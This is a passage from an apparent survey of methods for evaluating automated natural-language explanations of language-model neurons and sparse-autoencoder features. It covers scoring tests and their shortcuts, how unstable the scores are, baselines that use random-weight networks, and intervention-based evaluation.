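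Puri and colleagues also found this pattern in averages. They compared 1,000 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2b with 1,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. The features had higher purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67), which makes sense if features respond to fewer unrelated things but need more exact descriptions. An autoencoder with 65,000 features had lower clarity than one with 16,000 (0.46 against 0.57). They also evaluated neuron descriptions from an earlier project that had used simulation scores to train its explainer. The tenth of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest in clarity and responsiveness, and were worse in purity.

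### Explanations that consist of examples

If generated text is a good test of an explanation, an explainer could write the text and skip the description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained such an explainer from a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its input is a direction, a list of numbers like the one that the autoencoder uses to compute a feature's activation. The explainer writes a short text x, the researchers run x once through the original model, and the score is

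s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where v is the direction and hₜ(x) is the activation at token t. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The explainer first learned from existing pairs of directions and texts, and then practised by writing texts and receiving this score as a reward. No other model has to judge whether the text is a good explanation.

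De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the method on 512 features from an autoencoder that they had not used in training. For 89% of the features, the best of eight texts activated the feature. For about 30%, it did so more strongly than anything in a 10-million-token sample of web text. For 6.5%, none of 64 attempts worked. Features that depend on position were especially difficult. The method failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those related to topics. The researchers suspect that a direction alone doesn't always determine the context in which its feature is active.

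The texts often convey a concept well. The researchers built directions for 334 known concepts, and a model that read eight texts for each direction picked the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time. When it read the best matches from web text instead, it was right 61.4% of the time. Picking a concept from ten options is easier, though, than describing exactly what the concept includes and excludes.

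A second model wrote descriptions of features from the generated texts. In a detection test on real passages, these descriptions covered only 38% of the active ones, compared with 71% for descriptions written from web text. They were better at rejecting inactive passages, so they were specific but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this narrowness to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since the explainer is rewarded for finding the single best match. By their measure, eight generated texts were equivalent to only 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for web passages. Choosing the most varied generated texts didn't close the gap, but this selection couldn't add kinds of text that the explainer never wrote.

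A list of examples also doesn't show what the examples have in common, or which similar texts would fail to activate the feature. Running "Don't stop now" and "I won't stop asking" through the model would confirm that both activate the "stop" feature. But a reader could still conclude that the feature represents persistence, refusal or simply the word "stop", and would not learn that "the bus will stop here" doesn't activate it.

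### Finding the source of a low score

A low detection score could mean that the unit has no clear pattern, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the scorer misapplied a good explanation. Paulo and colleagues give two examples in which the explainer was clearly responsible. One feature responds to "buffer", "buff", "buffet" and *Buffy*. When the explainer saw only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, it wrote about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it saw a random selection of active passages, it wrote a broader description that scored 0.93. The other feature responds to descriptions of food. Here the random selection produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest passages produced one about food that scored 0.89.

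The score also depends on the scorer. When Paulo and colleagues kept the features and the explainer the same but replaced a scorer of 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with one of 8 billion, the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.69.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features without an explainer. In their intruder test, a person or a model reads four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. All five passages have marked tokens, but the intruder's are chosen at random. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2, and averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

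Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although it usually found the features somewhat harder to interpret. Its scores also correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. A feature with a high intruder score and a low detection score probably has a pattern that the explainer failed to describe. If both scores are low, the feature may lack a clear pattern, or the judge may be too weak to find it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged only 27% on the intruder test.

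A feature can get a high intruder score even when its exact boundaries are unclear, because the intruders are passages that activate some other feature, and most of them will be unrelated to the one under test. For example, someone who wrongly believed that a feature was active on every "stop" could still easily separate four passages containing "don't stop" from one about tax law.

Kim and colleagues had experts inspect the evidence to try to locate each failure. Their DECODE system shows a feature's active passages and three explanations, each with scores for detection, fuzzing and text similarity. The experts first look for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily, as with the "sta" words and "state". They then decide whether the explanations of the remaining features are adequate. If not, they choose one of three failures: the explainer missed a pattern in the wording, the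 explainer missed a pattern in the context, or the autoencoder produced a feature whose active passages have no coherent pattern (called noisy activation).

Three experts each assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384. For each expert, 45% to 51% of features came out as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy, so most failures seemed to come from the autoencoder. These percentages are rough, because the classifier did poorly on a reference set of 233 features that Kim and colleagues built, labelled by Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the authors. The classifier's labels reached an F1 of only 0.23 to 0.29, averaged over the five categories, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own labels.

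The experts may also call a feature "noisy" only because they found no pattern in the passages they read. The feature that promotes "she" and "her" would look noisy to anyone who saw only the text that activates it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with a clear effect on the output may need their own category. They also have no category for mistakes by the scorer.

The scores alone were a poor substitute for this inspection. When Kim and colleagues assigned categories automatically from their system's default thresholds, they identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% as well-explained. Individual experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

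## High scores without a true explanation: shortcuts, unstable settings and untrained networks

A high score supports an explanation only if the scorer needed the explanation to achieve it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the test items behind several public sets of scores and found that simple rules could often beat the scorers without reading the explanation or the passages.

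### Fuzzing and the middle token

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs the features of language models, stores the results of fuzzing tests. Chen used 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 passages that activate the feature and 5 that don't.

The passages are 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia's software cuts the active ones to put the feature's strongest activation on the ninth token, which is the middle one, and it falls there in 91.3% of them. Fuzzing marks the active tokens, so the middle token almost always carries a mark. In the inactive passages, the software chooses which positions to mark with a random-number generator, but restarts it from the same seed each time. The marks therefore land on the same positions in passage after passage, and almost never on the middle one.

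A rule that predicts "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that were given the explanation averaged 0.838 on the same tests. The rule scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on 312 tests and lower on 59, and higher than Llama 3.1 70B on 437 and lower on 23. Because the rule doesn't use the explanation, its score would be the same whether the explanation was "the word stop", "stop after don't" or "legal clauses".

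The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is active. In active passages the software marks only the stronger activations, but it bases the number of marks in inactive passages on a count of all active tokens. As a result, inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. A rule that uses only this number scored 0.969.

Similar shortcuts work on tests from other software. Neuronpedia's newer tests on the model Gemma-2-2B use 127-token passages in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule scores only 0.552. But the inactive passages still have about twice as many marks, and counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 27 tests of 12 features. Chen also built test items with the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's open-source scoring program. Delphi marks one fixed position in every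 inactive passage, and answering "yes" unless that position is marked scored 0.978. It also uses the same seed to draw the explainer's passages and the test passages, so the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

### What the marks can give away

Chen also worked out the best score that any rule could get from the marks alone. In terms of how often a rule says "yes", balanced accuracy is

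BA = ½ · [1 + P₊(yes) − P₋(yes)]

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of that answer on active and inactive passages. A rule that reads only the marks says "yes" to certain patterns of marks and "no" to the rest. The difference P₊(yes) − P₋(yes) is therefore at most the total variation distance TV, which is the largest gap in probability that any set of patterns can have between the two kinds of passage. This gives

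BA ≤ ½ · (1 + TV)

Delphi marks its fixed position in all inactive passages but in only 4.3% of active ones. The gap is 0.957, and ½ · (1 + 0.957) is about 0.98, the score the simple rule reached.

If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. Researchers could arrange this by copying the marks of a randomly chosen active passage onto each inactive one. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or score any items with it. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

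### Which passage and which token

The passages used in simulation have no marks either, but their selection and order can still help a predictor. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five strongest passages first. On 400 neurons, Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token. The rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen devised the rule only after looking at the data. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so the result describes the files rather than how GPT-4 made its predictions.

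The rule scores this well because the simulation score pools the tokens of all passages. Suppose a neuron is tested on ten passages of 64 tokens, and it is equally active on 16 tokens in each of the first five and silent in the other five. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest gives a correlation of 0.38, even though the rule does not distinguish active tokens from inactive ones in the same passage.

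A pooled correlation splits exactly into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

r_w is the correlation between the real and predicted activations after each has had its passage average subtracted. It measures how well the predictions distinguish between tokens within a passage. r_b is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

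A rule that predicts one value for a whole passage has η̂ = 1, so the first part is zero and the rule's score cannot exceed η. On the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288. A predictor given only each passage's average activation would therefore have scored much higher than GPT-4.

Chen also gave GPT-4's labels to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev averaged 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of this lead came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them, so Jev was mainly better at judging a neuron's overall activity in a passage. The lead disappeared when Chen compared the two models by rank correlation.

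### Whether the scorers used the shortcuts

These results do not prove that the language models took the shortcuts. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. That inference affects the marks' positions in the inactive passages, but not their number. If those positions had been uniformly random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880 and would no longer have clearly outperformed the language models.

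The best way to test whether the models relied on the middle token's mark is to look at items where that rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features in the catalog provided only 16 such items for each of three language models. In 11, the feature was active but the middle token was unmarked, and the models correctly accepted 9 or 10. In the other 5, the feature was inactive but the middle token was marked, and the models correctly rejected all 5. The models don't seem to have relied on the middle token, though 16 items are very few. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they did somewhat better on features where counting the marks also worked well.

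Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which features look best explained. Jev scored 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's passages and once on new passages without the position clue. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen applied a criterion set in advance and concluded that the test had not shown any harm to the ranking. The test could have missed a moderate effect, because the criterion detected distortion in artificial rankings only when the position clue had a weight of about 0.6 or more. The new passages were also longer and included more random text, which may explain some of the drop in the average.

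Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict from an explanation which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the new passages, the version trained with explanations scored only 0.193, evidently because it had learned to rely mostly on how the passages were cut.

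### Baselines and shuffled explanations

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. An earlier attempt, which joined four of Neuronpedia's passages end to end, had only moved the clue to the middle of each piece. Each feature got five passages that activate it and five random ones. The best rule that predicts activity at the same position in every passage, for all features, scored 0.015.

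Chen then shuffled the explanations given to the scorers, so that each feature had a label written for a different one. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models must have been using the explanations. Of Jev's original 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages.

A scorer can pass this check and still do worse than a rule that ignores the explanations. On Neuronpedia's passages, Jev clearly used the explanations but scored 0.478, while simply predicting activity on the middle token scored about 0.72. A researcher couldn't tell from Jev's score alone that the items were so easy, so Chen recommends publishing every score next to an explanation-free baseline, the best score a rule can reach on the same items without the explanation.

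Both checks concern the scorer and the test items. Neither would detect a label that is slightly too broad, such as "the word stop", which would easily score higher than a shuffled label.

### Scores that change with the settings

Even a scorer that reads every explanation carefully may give different results when researchers repeat a test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores depend on choices that researchers often treat as minor details. The study examined features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with four tests: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

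They changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, they varied the source of the text, using the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders had been trained), general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code. In another, they randomly drew ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest, and did this five times. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, had a model reword each explanation three times without changing its meaning, and compared three autoencoder designs. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

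Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores for the same feature. The ICC is close to 1 if one feature scores about 0.8 in every draw and another about 0.3, and close to 0 if both range from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the draw. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor.

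Simulation scores stayed consistent when the explanations were reworded, with an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. When different passages were drawn, the ICC fell to −0.02 and −0.05 (estimates can fall slightly below zero). Detection was the most consistent method overall, but its ICC across draws was only 0.18 and 0.07.

They also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. The table gives percentages for Pythia first and Apertus second.

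| Test | Text collection | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Each row adds up to roughly 100%, so the table compares these five sources with one another and leaves out the differences between features. Many papers use such scores to compare autoencoder designs, but the design accounts for 3% or less in seven of the eight cases. If a paper reports a slightly higher score for a new design from one text collection and one draw, the difference could easily be due to chance.

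The features at the top of the ranking changed too. Two top tens picked at random from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the top tens from different draws and found that the overlap for simulation, detection and purity was near or below this chance level. Someone who chose the ten best-explained features for closer study would have chosen almost entirely different ones after another draw. But rewording the explanations left the top ten for simulation and detection on Apertus almost unchanged.

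Some of the differences between text collections are real. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature that responds to programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia. They add that such differences in content can hardly explain why the top ten by simulation score also overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and the web pages, since they regard both as general text.

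The explanations stayed much the same. For one feature, five draws produced almost identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while the detection score stayed at 0.65. The researchers conclude that the noise came from the passages used for scoring.

Their simulation results may overstate the problem. The prompt asks for one number per passage, not one per token, so each correlation rests on far fewer predictions than in OpenAI's version. The average score on Pythia also changed from 0.52 in one draw to −0.12 in another. Random variation should mostly cancel out in an average over about 240 features, so something that affected all the features at once probably changed between draws. Such a shift lowers the ICC even when the features keep their order, but it would not explain why the top ten also changed.

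Fuzzing was unstable in almost every comparison, but its average score on Pythia was only 0.53 to 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. Scores differed so little between features that there was little for a second run to reproduce. The study also used only one scorer and one layer of each model. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting how well the results agree, which takes much less computation than training another autoencoder.

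### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A stable score from a scorer that reads the explanation can still mislead people about the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. These networks cannot have learned anything about language, yet the metrics did not distinguish them from trained networks.

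The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version had the weights from before training began. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained one. A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. As a control whose features should be impossible to explain, they fed the trained model a new random list every time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of "small" had nothing in common.

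For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features and then took the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The overlap does not hold everywhere, since the gap was wider in small models and earlier work on a one-layer model had found that scores did separate trained from random weights. The control's low score also suggests that this scorer was not relying on the marks, because the control should then have scored well too.

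The features of the random networks were mostly simple. One was active on "small" and another on "tasks". A third was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The explainer got even this one wrong, describing it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A random network can have such features because it passes on structure from its input. The token "tasks" always enters as the same list of numbers, and fixed random weights turn similar lists into similar outputs. The autoencoder can therefore set aside a feature for that token. Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concepts, nearly all of them zero, and D is a fixed matrix that squeezes them into fewer numbers. A random layer W turns this into

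Wx = (WD)z

which contains the same few active concepts, stored in different directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which this argument ignores. In small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this sparse structure and sometimes to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the structure comes mostly from the text or from the network.

Even in a random network, a feature can really be active on "tasks", so a high score for that label seems correct. But researchers usually want to know what a model has learned, and they can't tell that from a high average score, because a network that has learned nothing can get one too.

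The difference between trained and random networks does show up in another measure. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens,

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. The trained models also had some features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, meaning that they responded to many different tokens for a reason that the explainer could put into words. In random networks, the features that responded to many tokens generally scored badly. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, only that the average score fails to show it.

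### The same test on saliency maps

Researchers had run into this problem before language models wrote explanations. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly had the most influence on an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

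Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the weights became random. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without any trained model. Maps from some other methods still looked similar to the originals, showing the outline of a bird after many layers had become random, but their positive and negative contributions no longer matched.

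*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged this verdict. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and colleagues argued that the outcome depends on the pictures, because any reasonable map will highlight a single object in the middle of a picture, whatever the weights are. When they combined several objects or parts of objects in one picture, Guided Backpropagation passed. The choice of passages raises the same difficulty for text. If a test consists of features tied to single words, a trained network has little chance to do better than a random one.

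Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of trained and random networks, whereas Heap and colleagues compared the explanations' scores. If a method produces identical maps for a trained and a random network, it ignores what the trained network learned. Equal scores are a weaker finding, because completely different explanations can receive the same score.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title comes from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the large number of statistical tests. The paper argues that an explanation of a network is likewise an estimate from limited data, so researchers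 should report its uncertainty and test it against a specific alternative.

The alternative can be a network with random weights. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, then compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. But for autoencoder features, each random network would need its own autoencoder, so the test could require a lot of computation for large models.

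The paper tests this on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead. The embeddings therefore already contained some geographic information, and the later layers added a little. A comparison with guessing could not have shown this.

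Random weights are one of several possible baselines. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers to see whether that block matters, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy of the model. Some instead keep the trained model and randomize the autoencoder's dictionary. Each comparison tests something different, so the paper recommends that researchers state which one they used.

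Repeated draws measure how much an estimate varies, as in the work of van der Ben and colleagues, while comparisons with random networks show whether a score reflects anything the trained network learned. Neither helps when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, which the paper presents as the deeper problem. The paper does not require these tests in exploratory work, where a label may serve only to suggest which features to examine more closely.

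## Intervening on a single neuron or feature

A label can predict exactly when a unit is active and still be wrong about what the unit does, because separate weights control the two. A neuron's incoming weights determine its activation. The model then multiplies this activation by the neuron's outgoing weights, a fixed list of numbers called the output vector, and adds the result to its running representation of the current token. Training does not require the words that activate a neuron to resemble the words it makes more likely.

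Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in unrelated text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

### Ablating, swapping and steering

To find out what a unit does, researchers change its activation while the model is running. In ablation, they remove the unit's contribution, usually by setting the activation to zero or to its average. In steering, they raise the activation to a high value and look at what the model writes. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, they record the unit's activation on one input and substitute it while the model runs on another.

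Take a feature like the one in Pythia that promotes "she". Suppose the model is continuing "The doctor said that", and only "he", "she" and "they" are possible. The model gives each word a score z, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(word) = e^z(word) / Σ e^z

Let the logit be 2 for "he" and 0 for "they", and let the logit for "she" equal the feature's activation. That activation is 1 on this prompt and 2.5 on "The queen said that".

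| Intervention | Activation | "he" | "she" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Swap from "The queen said that" | 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Steering | 4 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

A label such as "function words and punctuation marks" might describe the feature's active passages accurately, but nobody could predict these changes from it.

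### GPT-4's labels under observation and intervention

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in both ways. The observational test used 300 neurons chosen at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label.

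These labels, which were among the best in the collection, had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. Their F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with their simulation scores, but those scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.

Some of the mistakes were systematic. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and was inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to "major" and "enormous". The researchers read 100 labels that did not account for some of a neuron's activity. In at least 6 cases, the neuron also responded to the opposite of the named concept, which the label had left out.

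The intervention test swapped neuron activations between inputs. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer.

The researchers expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they tested groups of neurons. They picked common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, and for each one they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL always got right, such as naming a country's capital. They swapped a growing percentage of neurons, starting with those that GPT-4's labels linked to the concept with the highest confidence. For comparison, they also swapped randomly chosen neurons and, separately, neurons whose activity on the test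 inputs best tracked the concept.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than the neurons that best tracked the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the test could detect an effect when the group included the right neurons. This was a demanding comparison because the best-tracking neurons were selected by their activity on the same inputs used in the test.

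The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the labels than the group result, because the measure counts only complete changes of answer. A neuron can make the right word more likely without being strong enough to change the answer.

### Scoring a label by the model's output

The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues does register small pushes. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation increased. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation z is as a description of what each text contains in unusual amounts:

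S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the scorer gives "she/her pronouns" a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.08 after the steered one, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

The explainer in this method receives the next words whose probabilities rose most under steering. In one example from its prompt, increasing a unit's activation after the text "For some reason" raises the probability of "one" by 0.14. This and similar changes on other texts lead to the explanation "numbers".

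Strong steering can make almost any feature look easy to explain, since a model that repeats one word forever is simple to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and normal probabilities of the next token:

D = Σ p_normal · log(p_normal / p_steered)

In the pronoun example, D is 0.08 for the ablation, 0.25 for the swap and 1.00 for the steering. For each feature, the researchers searched for the activation that brought D within about 10% of the chosen value.

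On a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of an autoencoder with random weights, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Many features that looked uninterpretable when tested by fuzzing had clear effects on the output. One makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. In early layers, nearly every feature scored low, probably because much computation still lies between the feature and the output.

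An explanation of this kind may correctly describe a feature's effect but omit when the feature is active, which is the opposite of the gap in an ordinary label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on competitive business text and promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature produces phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

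They compared labels written from top passages with labels from two cheaper sources. One source is the feature's direction v itself, which they multiply by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The other source is a steering experiment, which lists the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is fixed at a high activation on 32 random prompts. An explainer turns the tokens from each source into a description.

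The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers steered the target feature and two random ones while the model continued openings such as "I think". GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

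Labels from top passages did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens generally did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Giving the explainer all the evidence, or joining the separate descriptions, usually did best on both. For Gemma-2, the gain was 6% to 10% over the best single method. The output test remained hard: scores were about 66% for features of the residual stream (the list of numbers passed between layers) and 45% to 50% for features of feed-forward blocks. The test is also coarse, because a vague description can be enough to tell one feature from two random ones.

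Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both kinds of description for 100 features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the other, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

Output evidence also helps with "dead" features, which have no known activating text. Prompts built from the promoted and suppressed tokens activated 62% of the dead features tested between layers, but only 9% of those in feed-forward blocks. The method has trouble with features that are hard to describe in words, such as those that track a token's position.

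The difference matters when choosing features to steer a model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better.

### Goodfire's tests on Qwen

The interpretability company Goodfire reported much better results for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that runs only some of its feed-forward blocks on each token. Its neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations. Agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model used in several tests.

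In the detection test, the judge distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This shows that the descriptions capture the main subject of a neuron's activity. But random text rarely contains near misses, so a description as broad as "the word stop" could score just as well.

In the simulation test, the judge predicted a neuron's activation token by token. Ablating the neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place undid 73% of the reversible damage. For example, if ablation raised the model's error by 0.10 and the best possible restoration removed 0.08 of that, the simulated activations would remove about 0.058. Unlike a correlation, this test weights mistakes by how much they affect the model's predictions. OpenAI tried a test of this kind in 2023 but found it too expensive to use widely.

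But the test doesn't check whether a description is right about the neuron's effect. The simulated activation still passes through the neuron's real output vector, which produces the effect whether or not the judge knows about it. A description that covered only when the neuron is active could get the same score.

Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had done this for about 30% of their features, comparing against a sample of 10 million tokens. A description must be quite specific to produce such text, but as with other generated examples, the test cannot reveal triggers that the description leaves out.

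The simulation result applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run, the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. That is a good reason to study the strong activations first. But the average could rise this little even if weak activations matter a great deal on rare inputs, and a description tested only at the extremes may be wrong about those inputs.

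In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He adds that the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. Success on ordinary text is limited evidence about behavior in such situations.

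The new results still weaken the case against neurons that *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* made in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So a neuron can have an accurate label even if swapping it alone never changes an answer.

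### How interventions mislead

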